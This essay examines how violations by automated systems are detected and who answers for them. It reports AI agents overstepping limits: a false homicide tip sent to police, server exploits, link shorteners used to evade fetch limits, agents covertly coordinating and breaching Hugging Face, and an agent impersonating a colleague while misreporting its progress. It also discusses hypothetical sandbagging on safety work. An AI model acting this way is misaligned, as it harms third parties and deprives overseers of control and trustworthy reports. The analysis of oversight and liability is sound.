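On 18 July 2026, a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, sent an invented tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. Anthropic had set it to make up example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out. The model wrote that it had seen someone matching the description near the scene, although the page contained no description.

Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police learned of the tip on 7 October, when Anthropic told them. The model had sent it 81 days earlier, and that delay includes the time Anthropic took both to find the tip and to report it. The department called the delay unacceptable. Officers then found the tip in the website's records, marked as spam and never forwarded. The spam label kept the tip from wasting a detective's time, but it also meant nobody in the department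 had a reason to ask who had sent it.

Anthropic had forbidden its Claude model to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive. But Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the company's report as saying that the instructions "did not rule out form submissions". A monitor could easily enforce a ban on all forms, but that would also stop the model from using a search box. The narrower ban on destructive submissions allows searches, though someone has to decide whether a false tip to the police is destructive.

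The tip was one of several cases in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Models also exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, reached data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get around limits on a tool for fetching web pages. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. In most cases, the model could not complete the task as given and worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the real-world impact minimal but turned off live internet access for all internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

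### Warnings that different teams received

At OpenAI, staff noticed signs of trouble weeks before agents under evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Singh (2026), in *Detecting AI Agent Failures Is Not Enough to Govern Them*, reconstructs the sequence from OpenAI's technical report:

1. Security staff found that agents were using a shared software service as a message board. They advised that the evaluation did not need to stop.
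2. Agent activity later disrupted the service, and OpenAI took it offline.
3. The people who led the response to the disruption did not know about the message board. They fixed the vulnerability they had found, tightened access and let the evaluations resume.
4. The agents set up a message board again, so that what one discovered in its task could help others in theirs.
5. Agents gained unauthorised access to Hugging Face.

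In Gaube and colleagues' terms, the cue was available and someone detected it, but interpretation failed. Each team saw the kind of problem it usually handled. An infrastructure engineer saw a service fault, while a researcher reading one transcript could see an odd series of actions but not its connection to other runs. More reviewers reading one transcript each would not have helped much.

OpenAI was not yet using its current monitoring of models' written reasoning during these evaluations. It has since run that monitoring on the incident's records and reports that security staff would have had over a day's warning, as Singh notes. The result is encouraging, but OpenAI already knew what the monitor had to find, and Anthropic's experience shows that a model's reasoning can also mislead a monitor.

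METR published an independent investigation in August 2026. According to Singh, OpenAI gave METR more than a thousand unredacted transcripts, which it used to reconstruct how the agents had worked together. METR needed AI tools to get through the transcripts and found the tools' conclusions hard to verify in the time it had. The agreed scope excluded how well OpenAI had investigated the incident and whether its planned fixes would work. METR acknowledged that worry about whether developers would invite it back had influenced some judgements during drafting and redaction, but it stands by its substantive conclusions.

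### Violations that only a comparison reveals

Each violation described so far left at least one transcript in which a reader could have identified the forbidden action. That isn't possible when a model quietly does worse work than it could. For example, a developer might require its model either to do its best or to refuse openly, and the model might put less effort into safety research without saying so.

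Suppose also that the developer gives the model matched coding tasks, some framed as safety research and others as research to make models more capable. The model completes 10% of the graded items under the safety framing and 16% under the capability framing. The violation is that the model presents poor work as its best.

A supervisor who reads one result has almost no chance of detecting that the model is underperforming. The model fails 84% of items when it works normally and 90% when it underperforms. A failure is therefore only 1.07 times as likely when the model underperforms (0.90 / 0.84), which is far too little evidence to justify a report. If the items are independent, a tester needs about 490 under each framing for an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference. Items from the same task tend to succeed or fail together, so the real number is probably higher.

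Even a large sample of tasks can't show that a model is holding back unless there is a comparison. A 10% success rate on a thousand safety tasks could mean that the model is holding back or that the tasks are difficult, and the supervisor of a real project has no identical project with a different label to compare it with. A supervisor who wants to detect this kind of violation has to create the comparison, for instance by assigning some tasks twice under different descriptions, and has to guess which difference in description affects the model's performance.

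Unequal treatment of two groups of applicants is hard to see in single cases for the same statistical reason. The OpenAI message board was different because the connections between runs mattered. A list of which runs had written to the same service might have revealed it, but counting successes and failures would not have.

### Evidence that no agent used

In many failed runs, a careful reader would find evidence of the error in a single transcript. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, examined 95 failed runs of multi-agent AI systems. In 72% of them, the transcript contained evidence contradicting the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. A problem was flagged in 31% of the runs, but no response removed the error.

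Errors also began early, at a median of 18% of the way through the run, and the median gap between the start of an error and the visible failure was another 67% of the run. A person who checks an agent only when its output looks wrong will usually do so long after the error began.

In one run from a simulated software company, an agent violated a constraint. It had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some files. It was logged into the company chat as an administrator and renamed its own account "Alex Turner", which its task did not authorize. It then sent the question to somebody else and reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. Nobody restored the account name. The agent could see both the renaming and the misdirected message in the log.

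An AI model, Claude, annotated each run after reading the whole transcript and knowing that the run had failed, which makes contradictions easier to spot. The sample also contains no successful runs, so it gives something like a hit rate but no false-alarm rate. If successful runs contain just as many contradictory statements, a monitor that reacts to every contradiction would mostly interrupt good work.

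### Undetected failures in public databases

In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) sorted 695 incidents from two public databases into 12 kinds of failure. An incident can belong to more than one. The category "failure goes undetected" covers 152 incidents (22%) in which nobody noticed an error before it affected later actions or other people. The table gives this category and four others that relate to limited control.

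| Kind of failure | Incidents | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The agent goes beyond what the user delegated | 261 | Asked to find cheap eggs, an agent bought a dozen |
| The failure goes undetected | 152 | A coding agent wrote an access check that let in the people it should block, and more than 170 applications shipped with it |
| The failure is visible, but there is no time to stop it | 60 | An agent deleted a company's database and its backups in about nine seconds |
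| An attempt to stop or hand over fails | 42 | An agent went on deleting a user's emails after she repeatedly told it to stop |
| The user cannot see what the agent is doing | 38 | An agent tidying a desktop removed a folder with about 15 years of family photographs |

Besides silent violations, the category of undetected failures includes ordinary mistakes, such as invented references in a consultant's report, some of which a quick check would have exposed. It leaves out every failure that is still undetected, since an incident enters a database only after someone has noticed it. The 152 incidents are therefore cases of late detection, and their share of the total cannot show how often agents' failures stay hidden. Wang, Zhu and colleagues treat the counts as a description of the public record.

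The databases also miss many reported incidents. Of incidents with "agent" in the title, one database listed 20 and the other 16, and only six appeared in both. If each had drawn independently from the same pool, the pool would contain about 53 incidents (20 × 16 / 6), of which the two together list 30. The true pool is probably larger, because both databases rely on press coverage and so tend to pick up the same prominent cases. The estimate excludes incidents that nobody reported.

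### Delegated discretion

After the Hugging Face breach, many people said OpenAI's agents had gone rogue. Singh objects that this treats the agents' autonomy as the cause and draws attention away from the company that set up the conditions. Developers train agents to persist with difficult tasks and then let them choose how to proceed. Singh and Samir Passi call this freedom "delegated discretion" in *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026). The company grants the freedom and decides which systems the agent can reach, so it remains responsible for keeping the agent within limits, even when nobody there could have predicted the particular action.

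This also answers Matthias's argument that a manufacturer who cannot predict a learning machine's actions does not control them. OpenAI may have been unable to predict that its agents would enter Hugging Face, but it could decide whether they could reach outside systems and whether to resume after the first warning.

An engineer at Amazon assigned the company's coding agent, Kiro, to fix a bug, and the agent inherited the engineer's elevated access. It used that access to bypass a rule that two people must approve changes to live systems, and took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours. Wang, Zhu and colleagues conclude from incidents like this that whoever configured the deployment is partly responsible, since the configuration determines what a person can see, stop or undo.

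The argument is less decisive when several organisations set the conditions. Anthropic ran the exercises in which its models attacked real companies, but an outside partner had built them. In the British tests, Anthropic and OpenAI had trained the models, while the institute opened the internet connection and wrote the faulty prompts. Delegated discretion is the reason these organisations are responsible rather than the agents, but it does not determine how to divide the responsibility among them.

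To remedy the split warnings at OpenAI, Singh also proposes requiring a safety team to assess the findings of both research and security staff before an interrupted evaluation can restart. The team could refuse a restart and would have to record its reasons. Singh draws on the sociologist Diane Vaughan's study of the Challenger space shuttle disaster, in which each decision to accept a known defect became a reason to accept the next. Repairing a service and switching it back on can have the same effect, because the repair makes the earlier warning look settled. OpenAI says it is clarifying who can stop evaluations and who can authorise restarting them.

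### What developers report about themselves

Apart from the institute's account, most of what is known about the 2026 incidents comes from the companies whose models caused them. A developer that keeps complete transcripts and searches them will find violations, and may then face headlines and complaints from the police, while one that deletes its logs after a week will have little to disclose. The number of incidents a company reports depends on how hard it looks as well as on how its agents behave, so ranking developers by that number could rate the least careful one best.

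Companies also choose where to look for incidents. Anthropic's large search mainly covered records of testing and training, where safeguards are often off and the company holds the transcripts. Nearly all the serious incidents that it and others have disclosed come from such settings. UK AISI found no clear indication of similar activity outside testing, but the incident in its own controlled environment went unnoticed for up to three days. A small business that runs an agent overnight is less likely to have a security team that notices unusual traffic.

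How the developer describes an incident also matters. In July, Anthropic said the models thought they were in a simulation. It revised that explanation about six weeks later, and outsiders could not have corrected it without the transcripts. Anthropic has since published the transcript from the Mythos 5 incident. For the October cases, it withheld the names of the affected organisations, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. These are good reasons, but without the names, readers cannot check whether the impact was minimal.

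Different parties can correct one another's reports where their knowledge overlaps. The institute told OpenAI what its own model had done, and GitHub could confirm which of those actions had broken GitHub's rules. In the case of the false tip, the police had the message but no reason to suspect that an AI model had sent it, and Anthropic had the transcript but took weeks to find the message in it. Either could have discovered the problem sooner if the submission had been labeled as coming from an automated agent.

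## How law, courts and public opinion allocate responsibility

When an automated system breaks a rule, the law can hold its manufacturer, its owner, the company that uses it or the person who supervises it responsible. A duty to prevent violations does little good if it falls on someone who cannot detect them. But a manufacturer or insurer can still pay compensation for a harm that nobody noticed in time, and the prospect of paying gives it a reason to improve detection.

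### Providers and deployers under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act splits the oversight of high-risk systems between the provider, which develops the system, and the deployer, which uses it. High-risk systems include many of those used in education, credit scoring and asylum decisions, as well as safety components of regulated products. As the European Commission's *Article 14* sets out, providers must design these systems so that the people who oversee them can:

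- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse the output;
- stop the system in a safe state.

For systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other bodily features, two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. EU or national law can waive this second check for police, border and asylum authorities.

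The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the deployer's duties. A deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and must monitor the system according to the provider's instructions. If the deployer has reason to think the system presents a risk, it must suspend use and notify the provider and the authorities. It must also keep any system logs it controls for at least six months.

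The two articles deal with what Sterz and colleagues call epistemic access and causal power. Neither mentions performance targets, which gave Robodebt's staff a reason to let wrong notices through.

If the warehouse robot counted as high-risk, its provider would have to make sure it could be monitored, and a log of pick-ups and drop-offs would hardly be enough. The warehouse company would have to support the supervisor, which would make it harder for the manager to refuse a sensor. The Act places these duties on parties that could make the violation detectable. The duty to suspend use is weaker, because it begins only when the deployer has reason to suspect a risk, and a violation with no visible signs gives it none. The logs may also be deleted before anyone checks them, since the minimum period for keeping them is six months. Anthropic found one of its models' intrusions about seven months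 after it happened.

None of these duties applies yet. The rules for stand-alone high-risk systems were due to apply in August 2026, but the EU postponed them that summer. The Council of the EU's *Timeline* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems embedded in products. The amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), attributes the heavier-than-expected burden on companies partly to delays in preparing technical standards.

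The same law also weakens a general duty to train staff. Providers and deployers previously had to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough, but now they must take measures to support that understanding. The law's recitals also narrow what counts as a safety component. Whether software has a safety function depends on the purpose its provider intends, and software meant only to improve performance or efficiency has none. The provider of the warehouse robot's route planner might therefore argue that the planner was meant only to save time.

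### Who controls the causes of automation bias

In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) argue that the Act's division of duties does not match what psychologists know about the causes of automation bias. As far as they know, Article 14 is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias. Article 14 requires providers to enable overseers to remain aware of the bias, but the deployers' duties in Article 26 do not mention it.

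Providers control the design of the system, its interface and its instructions. But the research that Laux and Ruschemeier cite also links automation bias to tiredness, workload, task difficulty, training, the social environment and whether people have to answer for their decisions. Deployers control most of these factors. For example, a provider that puts a warning on the screen still cannot stop an employer from giving one person 400 cases a day.

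Laux and Ruschemeier propose to close the gap by interpretation. Article 26 requires "competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support", and they think this can plausibly be read together with Article 14. Deployers would then have to address automation bias as far as they control its causes. A court could accept this reading, but it could also conclude that lawmakers deliberately left the bias out of Article 26, since they named it in Article 14.

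The life-support experiments fit their argument. Having seen the aid fail once made a significant difference, and an employer could arrange that experience. The type of aid, which a provider would choose, made no significant difference.

Awareness of automation bias is a modest goal. Knowing their car's limits was not enough for some of the drivers on the test track. Laux and Ruschemeier expect some providers to treat the duty as met once the manual explains that automation bias exists. They therefore want Article 14 to require measures that make the bias less likely. They suggest that the technical standards refer to the current state of research, so that the required measures change as the evidence does.

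A law aimed only at excessive trust may encourage excessive distrust. Providers could protect themselves by designing systems that prompt people to override more often. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that deployers would then bear the consequences of wrong overrides, along with the people whose applications or diagnoses were affected. The Act does not mention excessive distrust, which they read as a possible choice to tolerate human error so long as people make the decisions. The physicians who rejected correct recommendations about heart sounds made the kind of error this choice would tolerate.

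### Proving that an overseer deferred too readily

To enforce the duty, a regulator must show that automation bias occurred, and it can rarely do so from one bad decision. An overseer who approves a wrong output may have trusted the system too much, or may have checked the output properly and made a mistake. Telling the two apart requires evidence from many decisions, and Laux and Ruschemeier think that re-creating the job as an experiment would usually be too expensive. They expect courts to rely on psychologists who review the working conditions and records, including time stamps. Time stamps are imperfect evidence, since some of the programmers who missed defects had taken a long time.

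The regulator also needs to know what the right decision would have been. Laux and Ruschemeier discuss a hiring system whose provider promises that every group's selection rate will be at least 80% of the highest group's rate. If the system invites three of ten women and four of ten men, the women's rate is 75% of the men's, which breaks the promise. Inviting one more woman would raise that figure to 100%. The employer's overseer might reasonably judge the original shortlist fair, and EU discrimination law does not bind the overseer to the provider's formula. An investigator would then have no agreed standard for calling the overseer's decision biased.

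The Act exempts certain systems from its oversight duties if they only support a human assessment, and providers decide for themselves before launch whether their systems qualify. Laux and Ruschemeier object that automation bias undermines this exemption, because a system's suggestion can determine a decision even when a person formally makes it.

Data protection law deals with that problem more directly. In its 2023 SCHUFA judgment, the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender's decision depends heavily on it. This can apply even when the lender's employee has full authority to decide otherwise. Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that a company could satisfy both oversight articles and still make an automated decision that data protection law restricts. The court's test concerns how much the score influences the outcome, which is close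 to what Douer and Meyer tried to measure as causal responsibility.

### Germany's technical supervisor

The AI Act's oversight articles do not apply directly to cars, which the EU regulates under separate vehicle rules. Germany amended its Road Traffic Act in 2021 to allow driverless vehicles in approved operating areas. The amendment also created the role of technical supervisor, a person who oversees the vehicles and can switch off the automated driving function or approve manoeuvres from a distance.

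The law does not require the supervisor to watch the vehicle continuously. If the vehicle could continue only by breaking a traffic rule, it must put itself into a safe state, propose a manoeuvre and send the supervisor the data needed to judge it. The supervisor then decides whether to approve the manoeuvre. The supervisor must also switch off the driving function when the vehicle indicates that this is necessary, assess the vehicle's reports about its own condition, and contact passengers if the vehicle has stopped.

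These duties fit what a remote supervisor can do, and the requirement to send data addresses one possible reason Waymo's agent gave a wrong answer about a school bus. But each duty begins only when the vehicle sends a signal. If a vehicle misreads a sign and classifies its own driving as lawful, it proposes nothing to the supervisor, who then has no duty to act.

In such cases, the law requires the vehicle's keeper, usually the company that runs it, to pay for injuries up to a legal maximum even if nobody was at fault. An injured pedestrian therefore does not need to prove that anyone could have detected the violation. The keeper must also carry insurance that covers both itself and the technical supervisor.

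### Immunity in Britain and notices in California

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 protects the person in the driving seat from prosecution for how a self-driving car drives, but only if the government has authorised the vehicle as able to drive itself safely and legally. While the self-driving feature is on, this "user-in-charge" commits no offence if the car speeds or runs a red light. They are still responsible for matters such as insurance, and must take over if the car alerts them to do so with enough time to respond. If they ignore the alert, their immunity ends when that time runs out.

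Responsibility for the driving passes to the company that obtained the authorisation. If nobody in the vehicle is ready to take over, a licensed operator also has duties. The authorities can demand information, impose fines and withdraw the authorisation, and a company that hides safety information may be committing a crime. The government must also monitor how authorised vehicles perform. In June 2025 it said it planned to bring the whole Act into force in the second half of 2027.

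Of the laws compared here, this one comes closest to putting the duty on whoever can detect the violation. The company has data from every vehicle and can compare thousands of similar trips, while a passenger told they may stop watching sees the road only by chance. The immunity would not have helped the operator in the Tempe crash, because she was testing an unfinished system and her job was to supervise it. It also does not cover driver-assistance systems, which leave the person legally in charge. To keep drivers from mistaking these systems for self-driving ones, the Act restricts marketing that suggests an unauthorised car can drive itself.

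In September 2025, police in San Bruno, California, stopped a Waymo car after an illegal U-turn but could not write a ticket because the car had no driver. A state law that took effect in July 2026 lets officers issue the manufacturer a notice of noncompliance rather than a fine. The manufacturer must pass the notice on to the Department of Motor Vehicles, which controls the company's permits. The notice mainly gives the department a record of violations that comes from outside the company.

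Suppose a driverless car runs a red light because its software misreads the signal as green. Its log shows a lawful crossing, and nobody is hurt. The table compares what would happen in each place, assuming the British Act is fully in force.

| Law | Who would have to answer | How they could learn of it |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | Probably not the technical supervisor, who had no signal to act on; the keeper must still see that the vehicle is safe to operate | A witness, a traffic camera or a later review of data |
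| Britain | The authorised company or the licensed operator | The same, and the company's own comparison with other trips at the junction |
| California | The manufacturer | An officer who saw it |

A Californian police officer, like the cameras on Austin's school buses, does not rely on the car's sensors. But an officer must be present to issue a notice, so police will catch very few of the violations on a quiet road. The British arrangement would complement the notices because it could catch far more violations, provided that the company looks for cases where its cars disagree with each other and the authorities check that it does.

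### Benavides v. Tesla

All three vehicle laws deal mainly with cars that drive themselves. When a car only assists its driver, the driver remains the supervisor, and American juries have had to decide how much blame the manufacturer deserves. In the first trial over a fatal crash linked to Tesla's Autopilot, the driver had been drinking, and the jury put no blame on the company. In *Benavides v. Tesla*, by contrast, the victims had been standing beside a parked car.

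On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. He dropped his phone and bent to look for it. According to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026), the car went through an intersection at about 62 mph (100 km/h) and hit an SUV parked on the shoulder. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon and injured Dillon Angulo.

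Benavides's family and Angulo argued that the car had three design defects: it let McGee use Autopilot on a road Tesla had not designed it for, it did not use a camera to check that he was paying attention, and it did not brake automatically for objects outside its lane. Their lawyers also said the car's data and video showed that Autopilot had detected the SUV but failed to warn McGee (Fortune, 2025).

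In a motion to overturn the verdict, Tesla (2025) replied that McGee alone caused the crash. He was pressing the accelerator, which overrode the car's cruise control, and he admitted that he would not have crashed if he had paid attention. Tesla added that its manual and warnings explained Autopilot's limits, and that no car sold in 2019 could have prevented the crash.

In August 2025 the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. McGee was not a defendant because he had already settled with the victims. The jury put Angulo's losses at $70 million, so Tesla's share is $23.1 million. Tesla owes Benavides's side another $19.5 million. The jury also awarded $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish and deter.

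The alleged defects differ in how easily the car could have detected the problem. A car that knows its position can check whether it is on a suitable kind of road, and a false alarm only deprives the driver of Autopilot. A camera can tell fairly reliably whether a driver is looking down. Braking for objects beside the lane is harder, since most parked cars are harmless. *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), filed in support of Tesla, argues that such a system would sometimes brake for phantom threats and cause rear-end collisions. This is a good objection to the braking claim but a weak one to the other two.

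The Chamber also argues that ordinary buyers in 2019 would not have expected any of these features, and that punishing a company for leaving them out will discourage it from offering driver assistance at all. Florida law judges a design by the technology available when the car was made, so the point about 2019 matters legally, but it matters less for deciding who could have detected what. McGee could have seen the stop sign had he looked up, and Tesla could have built a car that detected he was not looking. Tesla's best argument is that McGee was pressing the accelerator, because a car should usually accelerate when the driver presses the pedal. Even so, the car could have sounded a warning without overriding him.

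The same division of fault would have produced a very different result if McGee had been the plaintiff. Marquette Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) points out that most fatal Autopilot crashes have killed the driver, and that in most states a driver who was 67% at fault would recover nothing. In a state that only reduces damages in proportion to fault, a driver with losses of $70 million could still collect $23.1 million. A manufacturer that could have prevented several such crashes may therefore pay a large sum for one and nothing for the others, depending on who was hurt.

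District Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, where the case was still pending in August, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026). The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia have asked the court to reverse the judgment or, failing that, to cut the punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages, as Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports. On the present figures, the cut would reduce punitive damages from $200 million to about $128 million.

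### The revised Product Liability Directive

A European victim of a similar crash would soon be in a stronger position on several points. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which replaces one from 1985, covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Like its predecessor, it makes manufacturers pay for harm from defective products without proof that they were careless.

The new directive expressly counts software, including AI systems, as a product, but exempts free and open-source software developed outside commercial activity. Courts deciding whether a product is defective must consider its ability to keep learning after sale. A manufacturer that still controls a product, for example through updates, can be liable for a defect that arises later. This narrows the gap that Matthias described, because a manufacturer can no longer escape liability just by showing that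 the machine learned its dangerous behaviour after delivery. Compensation also covers the destruction of data not used for work, so a user whose AI agent deleted 15 years of family photographs might have a claim if the agent was defective.

The rules on evidence matter most for silent violations. A victim who presents a plausible case can ask the court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence. If the company does not comply, the court must presume that the product was defective. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the victim shows that the defect or link is likely. The company can rebut these presumptions, but they shift part of the risk of missing evidence to the party that decided what the system would record.

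The directive would also treat shared fault differently from the Florida jury. If a product defect and a third person's conduct together cause harm, the manufacturer remains fully liable to the victim. On the jury's figures in *Benavides*, a manufacturer would owe the victims the full compensation of about $129 million instead of a third of it, and could then try to recover part from the driver. European courts usually award far less, and the directive does not provide for punitive damages. A careless driver who is injured can still lose some or all of their own compensation.

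All this helps only people who know they have been harmed. An applicant unfairly rejected by a hiring program may never suspect it, and the directive does not cover discrimination as such. It also does not require manufacturers to look for violations, though a company that expects to pay for them has a reason to look.

### Whom people blame

The jury's decision to give McGee twice Tesla's share resembles a pattern in survey experiments. In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, Awad and colleagues (2020) had participants read short accounts of crashes in which a car killed a pedestrian. Each car had a primary driver, who drove, and a secondary driver, who could step in. Either could be a person or a machine. The accounts differed in who had made a mistake, and participants rated how much each driver was to blame.

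When only one driver made a mistake, participants blamed that driver more, whether it was a person or a machine. When a person and a machine shared control and both made mistakes, participants blamed the machine less. The second situation is usual in supervision, because a harmful machine failure generally reaches the public only after the supervisor has missed it. Awad and colleagues feared that the public would pay too little attention to faults in automated cars. They suggested that national rules might regulate the design of shared control better than juries would.

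*Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes that they cannot reasonably avoid* (Beckers et al., 2022) reports that participants blamed the driver most, even though they recognised that automation had made the driver less able to avoid the crash. Elish called this pattern a moral crumple zone. It suggests that explaining the limits of human attention to a jury may not be enough to change its verdict.

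*Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations* (Franklin, Awad and Lagnado, 2021) compared automated cars with human drivers who made mistakes in situations of varying difficulty. Participants took the difficulty into account, but blamed automated cars more than people, including in situations that might be harder for a machine. This result is compatible with findings that people blame machines less than humans, because each car in this study had only one driver. People seem to blame a machine heavily when it drives alone, but less when a person who also made a mistake can share the blame.

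If this pattern holds outside surveys, a manufacturer can reduce its share of public blame by keeping a supervisor in the car, even one who can do little. The surveys do not show how far real juries behave this way. Participants read a few sentences about an invented crash, whereas jurors in *Benavides* heard experts from both sides for weeks and discussed the evidence together. That jury blamed the driver most and still ordered Tesla to pay more than $240 million. A manufacturer can therefore owe a large sum even with the smaller share of the blame, although most of this award was punitive damages and may be overturned on appeal.

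### Human judgment over weapons

Military rules place more responsibility on the people who design, approve and deploy a system than on the operator who watches it. Since 2012, US policy has required autonomous weapons to allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the ...". The current Defense Department directive, revised in 2023, does not require a person to approve each target. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action.

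People can therefore exercise this judgment before the attack, when they choose the weapon, place and time. The directive requires realistic testing, training and, for many weapons, a review by senior officials before development and again before use. People who authorise or operate a weapon must also take appropriate care and follow the law of war.

This fits Douer and Meyer's finding that the person with the final say over each target may have little effect on the outcome. Testers can discover that a weapon mistakes ambulances for trucks by showing it hundreds of each, while an operator with two seconds and the weapon's own camera image may be unable to notice the mistake. But tests cover only the conditions that somebody thought of, and an enemy will try to create others. The word "appropriate" also lets the department that wants to use the weapon decide how much judgment is required.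 After a mistaken attack, it may be unclear whether the commander should have foreseen the error or the reviewers should have found it.

International rules are at an earlier stage. After 13 years of discussion, governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed on 21 November 2026 to start developing rules for autonomous weapons. *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (The Science Diplomat, November 2026) reports that experts have two years to draft a text and that governments have not decided whether it will be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement. It is not yet clear whether the text will assign the duty to detect an unlawful attack to the operator, the commander or the state.

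### Does required oversight make bad systems acceptable?

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) surveys 41 such policies and argues that many make matters worse. Green's first objection is that the policies assume people can oversee algorithms effectively, when the evidence suggests that they usually cannot. The second is that mistaken trust in a supervisor to catch errors lets an agency adopt a faulty or controversial algorithm that it would otherwise have had to reject. The agency and its supplier can then blame the supervisor when something goes wrong.

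On this view, asking whether the supervisor can detect violations comes too late, because the promise of supervision has already helped to justify the system. Green proposes that an agency first be required to show that an algorithm is appropriate for the decision at all, and to present evidence that the planned oversight works. The public could then review and reject the proposal before the agency used the algorithm.

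The experiments with coding agents and permission requests partly support Green's first objection. People caught some violations, but far too few for oversight to be the only safeguard. The experiments did not test the second objection, which concerns how officials use the promise of oversight.

A convincing reply accepts that human supervisors are unreliable and designs oversight to account for it. In *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Laux argues that democracies have long limited the damage fallible people in power can do by building distrust into their institutions, and that AI oversight can do the same. For instance, an agency could have a second office check a sample of the overseer's decisions and let the people affected challenge them. Dropping the requirement for human oversight would not remove a bad algorithm, and it might leave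 an applicant with nobody who has the authority to correct an obvious mistake.

The AI Act's text gives this reply some support. Article 14 treats oversight as a way to deal with risks that remain after a system has met the Act's other requirements, and it requires that people be able to oversee the system "effectively". Laux and Ruschemeier take that word as the legal standard. On their reading, a provider that never checks whether its oversight measures work has not complied, and an ineffective supervisor counts against the system instead of excusing it.

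Much of Green's criticism still applies as long as nobody has to prove that oversight works before a system goes into use. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that the best standard might be to test each oversight arrangement for automation bias, but doubt that lawmakers would impose the cost on every high-risk system. A regulator could plant known violations in the most dangerous systems first. If the supervisors missed most of them, the provider would have to improve the system or the display, and could not count the supervisors as a safeguard until it had done so.
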